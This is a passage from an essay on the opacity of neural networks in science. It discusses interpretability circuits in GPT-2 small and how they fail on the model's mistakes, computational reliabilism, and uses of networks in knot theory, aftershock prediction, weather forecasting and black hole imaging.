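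The accusation is only partly fair. Humphreys already made epistemic relevance depend on the kind of process, and nobody thinks merge sort is mysterious because it makes too many comparisons to check. But researchers can choose their goal after seeing the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision".

One remedy is to specify the question, the range of inputs and the precision before looking for parts. A part is then relevant if removing or changing it would change the answer within that range, whether or not the researchers included it in their explanation. The practical standard Williams and colleagues propose for decompositions is also demanding, because predictions can fail at any level of explanation.

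### A successful prediction and an incomplete account

By this test, the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are relevant to its answer about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced them with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento", as they expected. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the network as a whole has a role. But it does not rule out other relevant elements, and by Humphreys's definition an answer is opaque if even one relevant element is unknown.

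Another well-known explanation turned out to have a large gap. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) described how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The proposed circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads copy names from earlier in the sentence, while others use the fact that "John" occurs twice to steer the copying heads away from that name. The researchers used the circuit to write sentences that mislead the model, though they conceded that someone could have found such sentences without it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) claimed that circuits in general "provide complete explanations for a model's mechanisms".

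In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the sentences on which circuits do worst. For each of a million pairs of sentences, they ran the circuit on one sentence, gave the rest of the model activations from the other, and measured how far the result differed from the full model's prediction. Many of the largest differences for the name circuit involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts but matter when the gift is romantic. A circuit for completing a range of years with a later year did much better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

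Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits also reproduce a model's mistakes. They had GPT-2 small choose between the two names. With the other heads fixed at their average activations, the published circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 per cent of the sentences the model got right. It agreed on only 15.2 per cent of those the model got wrong, whereas choosing at random would have matched about half. Since there were only two names, the circuit gave the correct answer for the other 84.8 per cent.

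Such a gap is easy to miss because the mistakes are rare. In one test, the model made 225 mistakes in 26,000 sentences, so a circuit could reproduce none of them and still agree with the model more than 99 per cent of the time. The model might also have made these mistakes by narrow margins, which any small disturbance would reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared them with correct answers that had equally narrow margins, and a gap remained for this task.

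They then restored some of the computation the circuit omits by adding back 63 pieces, each one head at one kind of position in the sentence. On new sentences, the share of mistakes the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while its agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. For some mistakes, they could also trace how the restored heads influenced the copying heads and led to a particular wrong name.

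The clock-arithmetic network also did better without the parts that its explanation left out, which seemed a good reason to ignore them. Here, though, the improvement shows that the explanation is missing something relevant, at least for anyone who wants to know why the model chose the wrong name. The omitted heads are relevant even on Kästner and Crook's definition. But researchers found them with ordinary methods, so they are not evidence that some elements are unknowable. They do suggest that a complete explanation would have to be much larger, since the additions outnumber the original heads by more than two to one and a quarter of the mistakes are still unexplained.

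### Who knows the mechanism

Kästner and Crook say that machines could do some of the work of explaining large models, which is part of their reply to the objection that these models are too complex to explain. Rabiza describes an example from Anthropic, where researchers split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, and the researchers tested how well a model could predict from the description alone where the feature would be active. Descriptions of features scored better than descriptions of single units. But if a network has millions of features, no one will read more than a small share of the descriptions, so even if they were all correct, it is unclear who would know how the network works.

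A higher-level explanation of a neural network can be compared to a telescope, which lets an astronomer learn about Jupiter's moons without being able to derive the laws of optics. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* notes that philosophers have long discussed similar worries about scientific instruments, and cites Ian Hacking's 1983 discussion of microscopes. Hacking argued that we have reason to trust a microscope partly because instruments based on different physical principles show the same structures. The comparison works if a researcher reads a feature's description and then tests it by changing the feature, but not if nobody reads the description.

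The agent could also be a team of specialists. Humphreys wrote that no person or group could understand most computations in science, so he evidently allowed a group to be an agent. Kästner and Crook also describe the search for mechanisms as a collective effort. Suppose that 1,000 specialists each knew 30,000 different features of a model. Together they would know 30 million, but no specialist alone could explain an answer that depended on features known to several of them. If they could combine their knowledge, the process might be transparent to the group but opaque to each member. Kästner and Crook observe that ordinary people often trust a technology because they believe that someone understands it deeply, but there may be no such person if models write the explanations.

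The proof of the four-colour theorem suggests a third arrangement. Mathematicians understood why checking a certain list of maps was enough, and left the checking to a computer. People might similarly understand how features combine in general and leave the individual features to a machine. But Appel and Haken's program followed rules that people had written, and there was an exact standard for a correct check. Nobody has such a standard for describing features, and the model that writes the descriptions is itself a trained network.

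### Instruments and the nature of the agent

If "the agent's nature" excludes instruments, we can't know about atoms either, so essential opacity means little. If it includes them, what the agent can know changes as instruments improve, even though human nature does not. Humphreys's own work supports including instruments, because he described computers as extending human abilities.

An instrument helps only if it produces something people can understand. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) agrees with Humphreys that essential opacity sometimes makes "translation" impossible. In psychiatry, for example, experts can choose measurable features of brain images, such as cortical thickness, but a network constructs its own, and an instrument might detect one that nobody can interpret. Kästner and Crook reply that scientists regularly invent new concepts,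 and they see little reason to think that networks contain structure people could never grasp. Their view is close to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and neither has been proven.

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. Their example was the notebook of Otto, a man with memory loss who relies on it as other people rely on memory. On this view, a database of feature descriptions might be part of what a researcher knows. But Otto wrote his entries and can use each one as soon as he finds it, whereas a researcher who looked up one feature would still not know how it worked together with thousands of others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the same idea to AI systems. They argue that if a system relies on processes outside its network, a feature may only point to one of them, so explaining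 the network alone would not be enough.

The instrument's own opacity matters less when people can check what it produces. Mathematicians can verify a short proof without knowing how its author thought of it. If an opaque model had proposed the 12-part circuit for quotation marks, researchers could have tested the circuit by removing and changing its parts, and they would have understood the mechanism just as well. If the proposal had a million parts, they would have to rely on the model's track record. They might then be justified in believing the explanation, as computational reliabilism allows, without knowing the mechanism it describes. Using a second model to explain the first would raise the same problem.

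Researchers could test such a model on networks they already understand, like the hand-built curve detector. Success would be some evidence that the model is reliable, but that reliability might not extend to features for which people have no concept. Tests on ordinary text could also miss rare failures, as the early tests of the name circuit did.

### What the three readings must say about partial knowledge

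On the logical reading, partial knowledge cannot refute a claim of opacity, because the contradiction might lie in the part that remains unknown. Defenders of the claim then have to name an element that nobody could know without contradiction. The missing heads in GPT-2 small do not qualify, since researchers identified many of them. An agent with unlimited time could also know, without contradiction, that an explanation holds for every input, because a model that accepts only texts of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs to try.

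A defender of the human-limits reading has to say how large the elements are and which instruments a person may use. If the elements are single multiplications, no discovery about features will count against the claim. If they are the parts of the network that affect its answer, and instruments are allowed, each partial explanation is some evidence against the claim. Whether the claim holds then depends on how long the list of parts becomes once it covers rare cases. It might also hold for every individual but not for a group.

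On the present-means reading, a claim of opacity must specify a date, a network and a question. In 2022, researchers could explain how GPT-2 small usually chooses the right name, but the circuit they described did not account for most of the model's mistakes. By September 2026, an extended circuit reproduced three quarters of the mistakes in one test, and researchers had traced the causes of some of them. Such partial knowledge can make a claim of opacity false for one question about a network while it remains true for others.

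## Relying on opaque models in science

Scientists often use a network long before anyone has explained it. Durán and Formanek agree with Humphreys that most computations in science are essentially opaque to humans, but they deny that people should therefore distrust the results.

### Computational reliabilism

Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of justification that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Applied to simulations, this becomes:

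If S believes p because of the results of m, and m is a reliable simulation, then S is justified in believing p.

A scientist does not have to follow a model's steps to rely on it. In Goldman's example, if an espresso machine reliably makes good coffee, its next cup is more likely to be good, and a customer can rely on the machine without knowing how it works.

Goldman's theory does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek ask more of scientists, who have to give reasons for calling a method reliable. They name four sources of such reasons:

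- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves the underlying mathematical model correctly. Validation compares the results with measurements.
- *Robustness analysis.* Scientists see whether different models give the same result, and look for the shared structure that produces it.
- *A record of successes and failures.* Techniques that worked in the past lend support to new simulations built with them.
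- *Expert knowledge.* Experts choose the assumptions and judge which results are plausible.

Marco Ajelli and colleagues' comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy illustrates the second source. One simulation represented individual people, and the other represented whole populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but 5 to 10 per cent more of the population was infected in the population-level simulation. Ajelli and colleagues traced the difference to that simulation's assumption that people mix evenly. Scientists therefore have better grounds for trusting the predicted timing of the peak than the predicted size of the epidemic.

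Durán and Formanek regard expert knowledge as weak by itself, though they think it matters more in climate science, where data for validation are scarce. They also raise an objection to their own view. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from a random arrangement of residents. If the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty, the results are worthless, so researchers must show that the program is reliable, using methods that must themselves be reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this regress ends. But the same regress arises for a thermometer, so it is no special reason to distrust opaque computations.

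### Accuracy is not enough

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to algorithms in general and sorts the evidence for reliability into three types. Technical evidence includes accuracy in tests and how researchers collected their data. Scientific evidence concerns how well the algorithm draws on accepted theories and expertise. Social evidence comes from debate, replication and acceptance by other researchers.

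One of Durán's examples shows why he wants all three. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to tell from ID photos whether someone was a criminal. They used about 1,850 photos, some 1,120 of them of people without convictions. Given one photo from each group, the network would rank the two correctly about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original success depended on some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing the network's outputs, because criminality is a social and legal category and the network had no connection with what psychologists, sociologists or lawyers know about it.

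A strict reliabilist could object that Durán has changed reliabilism. If reliability is only a tendency to give true outputs, an accurate classifier is reliable whatever theories it ignores. The better reason to distrust the classifier is that it might be less accurate on other photos. The two sets of photos could have differed in ways unrelated to crime, and Durán doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied collection.

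He also argues that nobody can justify an output by pointing to the functions that produced it, because this would be circular. That seems too strong, because if inspection showed that the network relied on the lighting in the photos, we would have a good reason to reject its outputs even if it had done well in tests.

Other critics think reliability should not replace transparency. Creel holds that scientists need transparency to explain their results and to detect artefacts. Cynthia Rudin argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models designed to be understandable, and that with extra work such models can usually be about as accurate as opaque ones. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* replies that scientists can base their trust in a method on its performance, as they do with instruments. It grants that courts and hospitals may owe people reasons for their decisions, an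 obligation that does not arise when astronomers image a black hole.

### Why a trained network differs from a simulation

Verification is hard to carry over from simulations to neural networks, because there are usually no prior equations that a trained network's function should match. Engineers can verify the training code and the arithmetic, but they can check the learned function only against data, so they must rely almost entirely on validation.

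Suppose someone trains a network to predict how long a pendulum takes to swing back and forth, using only swings of up to 20 degrees. The time varies by less than 1 per cent over this range, so a network that always gave the same answer would do well in tests on such swings. But a swing of 90 degrees takes 18 per cent longer than a very small one. A simulation predicts this correctly because the pendulum equation also holds for large swings, and physicists have reasons independent of these measurements to believe the equation.

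Some networks are exceptions because they replace a slow calculation with a faster one, and researchers can verify them by doing the slow calculation for a sample of cases.

Robustness analysis is also less useful for neural networks. Thirty networks trained on the same data from different starting weights may all agree because of an error in the data. If they disagree, researchers usually cannot trace the difference to an assumption, as Ajelli and colleagues could. Experts choose a network's data and settings, but they cannot check its assumptions one by one to see whether each is reasonable.

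### Discovery and justification

Duede avoids much of this difficulty by asking what scientists do with a network's output. He thinks opacity matters mainly when they treat the output as a finding in its own right. If they use it only to decide what to investigate, they can use other means to justify what they find. Philosophers place the first use in the context of justification and the second in the context of discovery.

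His first case comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by geometric quantities and by algebraic ones, and suspected that the two were connected. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature σ, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, which suggested that a connection existed. They then measured how strongly the network's loss responded to each input. Three inputs stood out: a number λ, and the two parts of a complex number μ. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, which is the real part of λ/μ, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. After finding counterexamples to their first version, they proved that there is a constant c such that every knot K in a large class called hyperbolic knots satisfies

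|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj(K) measures how narrow that space becomes. The theorem limits how far the signature can be from half the slope. Its proof does not use the network, so a mathematician can accept the theorem without trusting the network.

Duede argues that Davies and colleagues did not have to look inside the network to find the three inputs, because the inputs were never opaque and the mathematicians could have found the important ones by trying different combinations. This is a fair point about the network's internal mechanism. But the mathematicians did need to know which properties the network relied on, and Boge worried that scientists might not be able to find this out. It was easy in this case because every input already had a name.

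The second case is a network that DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to predict where earthquake aftershocks would occur. Given one place with an aftershock and one without, it would rank them correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the best available theory. They compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede argues that a theory revised to include these quantities can be justified without relying on the network, because it agrees with basic physics, helps to explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory.

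This confirmation is less independent than a proof. If geophysicists tested the revised theory on the same earthquakes that had suggested it, an error in the data could favour both the theory and the network. Besides suggesting a hypothesis, the comparison made the network somewhat less opaque, because three quantities that account for nearly all of its predictions are a short, approximate description of its behaviour.

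### Whether opacity prevents understanding

Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that people can understand a phenomenon using a model that is neither simple nor transparent. In her view, the limit on understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* gives the example of a network that finds asteroid trails in telescope pictures. That network has little link uncertainty because astronomers already know what such trails look like. By the same standard, Wu and Zhang's network has a great deal of link uncertainty.

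Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, accepts that networks are useful for discovery, but asks whether they provide understanding in a simpler and more direct way. Suppose someone learns from a network that it will rain tomorrow. To understand why it will rain, she must meet several conditions, which Beisbart draws from existing theories of understanding:

- She has an explanation that contains no irrelevant information.
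- The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
- She accepts it and is justified in doing so.
- She can reason with it, for example to infer what would happen if the circumstances were slightly different.

In 2021, Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained 32 networks to forecast the weather, using almost no scientific knowledge about weather. The networks' forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, and other researchers' networks have since done better than conventional models. Such a network might contain an explanation of tomorrow's rain, but scientists typically don't know whether it does, so they cannot accept the explanation or reason with it.

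Beisbart concludes that networks rarely provide understanding in this direct way, but they can contribute to it when scientists use them in a longer investigation to find information that matters for an explanation. He thinks the more optimistic philosophers had this second use in mind, so part of the disagreement is about what "providing understanding" means.

His conditions limit what Sullivan's argument can establish. More accurate forecasts would strengthen the evidence that a network's outputs match the weather, but a forecaster with nothing else still couldn't say why it was going to rain. She would need to know what the network had learned, or have a theory from another source. In the earthquake case, geophysicists could reason from the stress measures.

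### Opacity in black hole imaging

The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make pictures of black holes. Its data are sparse, so many different images fit them, and algorithms have to fill the gaps. The data also arrive faster than researchers can analyse them, which makes fast neural networks attractive. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* asks when astronomers could trust such networks without explaining them, and proposes four conditions:

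- The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
- They first test the method in a domain they have already explored by other means.
- In a new domain, its results agree with those of independent methods.

The first two conditions always apply. The third is enough for routine work, such as monitoring a black hole that astronomers have already photographed at a similar resolution. They need the fourth for unfamiliar cases.

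The network for asteroid trails shows what the checks contribute. Researchers trained it on 1,488 trails that some 11,000 volunteers had found in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. It then reported 2,487 new trails, of which the scientists confirmed 1,701, or 68 per cent. The network's list was not very reliable on its own, but with expert inspection it produced results that astronomers could trust. These numbers do not show how many trails the network missed.

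Independence matters for the fourth condition. If three methods each produce a false feature one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will do so only one time in a thousand. If they share the assumption that causes the error, all three may still do so one time in ten. A method called PRIMO, for example, produced a sharper image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 than an earlier image made from the same observations. Its developers trained it on 30,720 simulated pictures, using an estimate of the black hole's mass that drew partly on the earlier image. Agreement between the two images is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* advises against relying on details finer than the telescope can resolve, because no independent method can check them.

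PRIMO is not a deep network, and the most troubling opacity in the paper lies in physical simulations rather than machine learning. Astronomers use simulations of hot plasma in strong gravity to interpret their images of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. They compared the simulations with eleven facts drawn from observation, and none matched all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test after a longer run. The astronomers do not know whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the numerical methods are at fault. So people may be unable to tell why a model fails even when they wrote its equations.

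These cases show that an opaque model can be adequate for a particular use. They are not evidence that the opacity is permanent, because nobody tried to explain the asteroid network and failed, but they also don't show that anyone could explain it.

### Who controls the research

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* examines Humphreys's claim that computers push humans away from the centre of science. It argues that scientists control a method to the extent that the method responds to standards their discipline accepts (*tracking*) and at least some scientists can follow how it produced its results (*tracing*). Biologists who copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, for instance, can compare each step with accepted benchmarks and explain the outcome.

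According to the paper, opacity weakens this control for some goals but not for others. A biologist who wants to explain a cancer has to show how genes, molecules and processes interact, and the models that predict best are too large for anyone to match their parts to these interactions. But a biologist who only wants to sort tumours into types can check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements. People also decide which problem a network should solve, which data to use, and whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm.

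The paper accepts that such decisions give scientists only partial control. Someone who chose the data and the measure of success may still not know that a network recognises cancer by an irrelevant mark on the scans. The paper adds that opaque tools can change a discipline's aims. Molecular biologists have traditionally looked for mechanisms, but using networks encourages them to predict and classify instead. If they do so, opacity may come to seem harmless partly because they have stopped asking about mechanisms, for which it matters.

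### Where evidence of reliability runs out

If a network makes no mistakes on 1,000 test cases, we can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 0.3 per cent, because a network with a higher rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so well. But this holds only if new cases resemble the test cases, and the mix of cases can change even if the network and the individual cases stay the same.

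A classifier might flag 95 per cent of people with convictions and 5 per cent of people without. In a collection like Wu and Zhang's, where about four people in ten have convictions, about 93 per cent of the people it flags would have convictions. In a group of 10,000 people of whom 100 have convictions, it would flag 95 of the 100 and 495 of the others, so only 16 per cent of the people it flags would have convictions.

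Durán concedes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, though reports disputed many of IBM's claims for it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the judgement of local doctors. Anyone who calls the system reliable therefore has to say for which patients and in which hospitals. This is a version of the generality problem, a standard difficulty for reliabilism. The same process belongs to many types, some reliable and others not.

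A network trained on one simulation can also fail on another simulation of the same thing. Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained a network to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, and it was accurate to about 10 per cent. But a network trained on galaxies from one family of simulations could not do this for galaxies from another. Nobody knew what the network had learned, so it was hard to tell which difference between the simulations caused the failure.

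Relying on a prediction can change the conditions that made it accurate. Durán discusses a network that predicted a low risk for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction was statistically correct, but doctors had wrongly assumed that it compared patients who received the same care. If a hospital gave asthmatic patients less care because of their low predicted risk, the prediction could become false. More tests on the old records would not have revealed this danger. Somebody had to ask how asthma affected the network's predictions and know what care the hospital gave these patients.

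People who know a network's mechanism can sometimes anticipate failures in conditions they have not tested, as Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit made possible for very long lists. Users of an unexplained network have to find such failures by trying new cases, and they may not think of the right ones.
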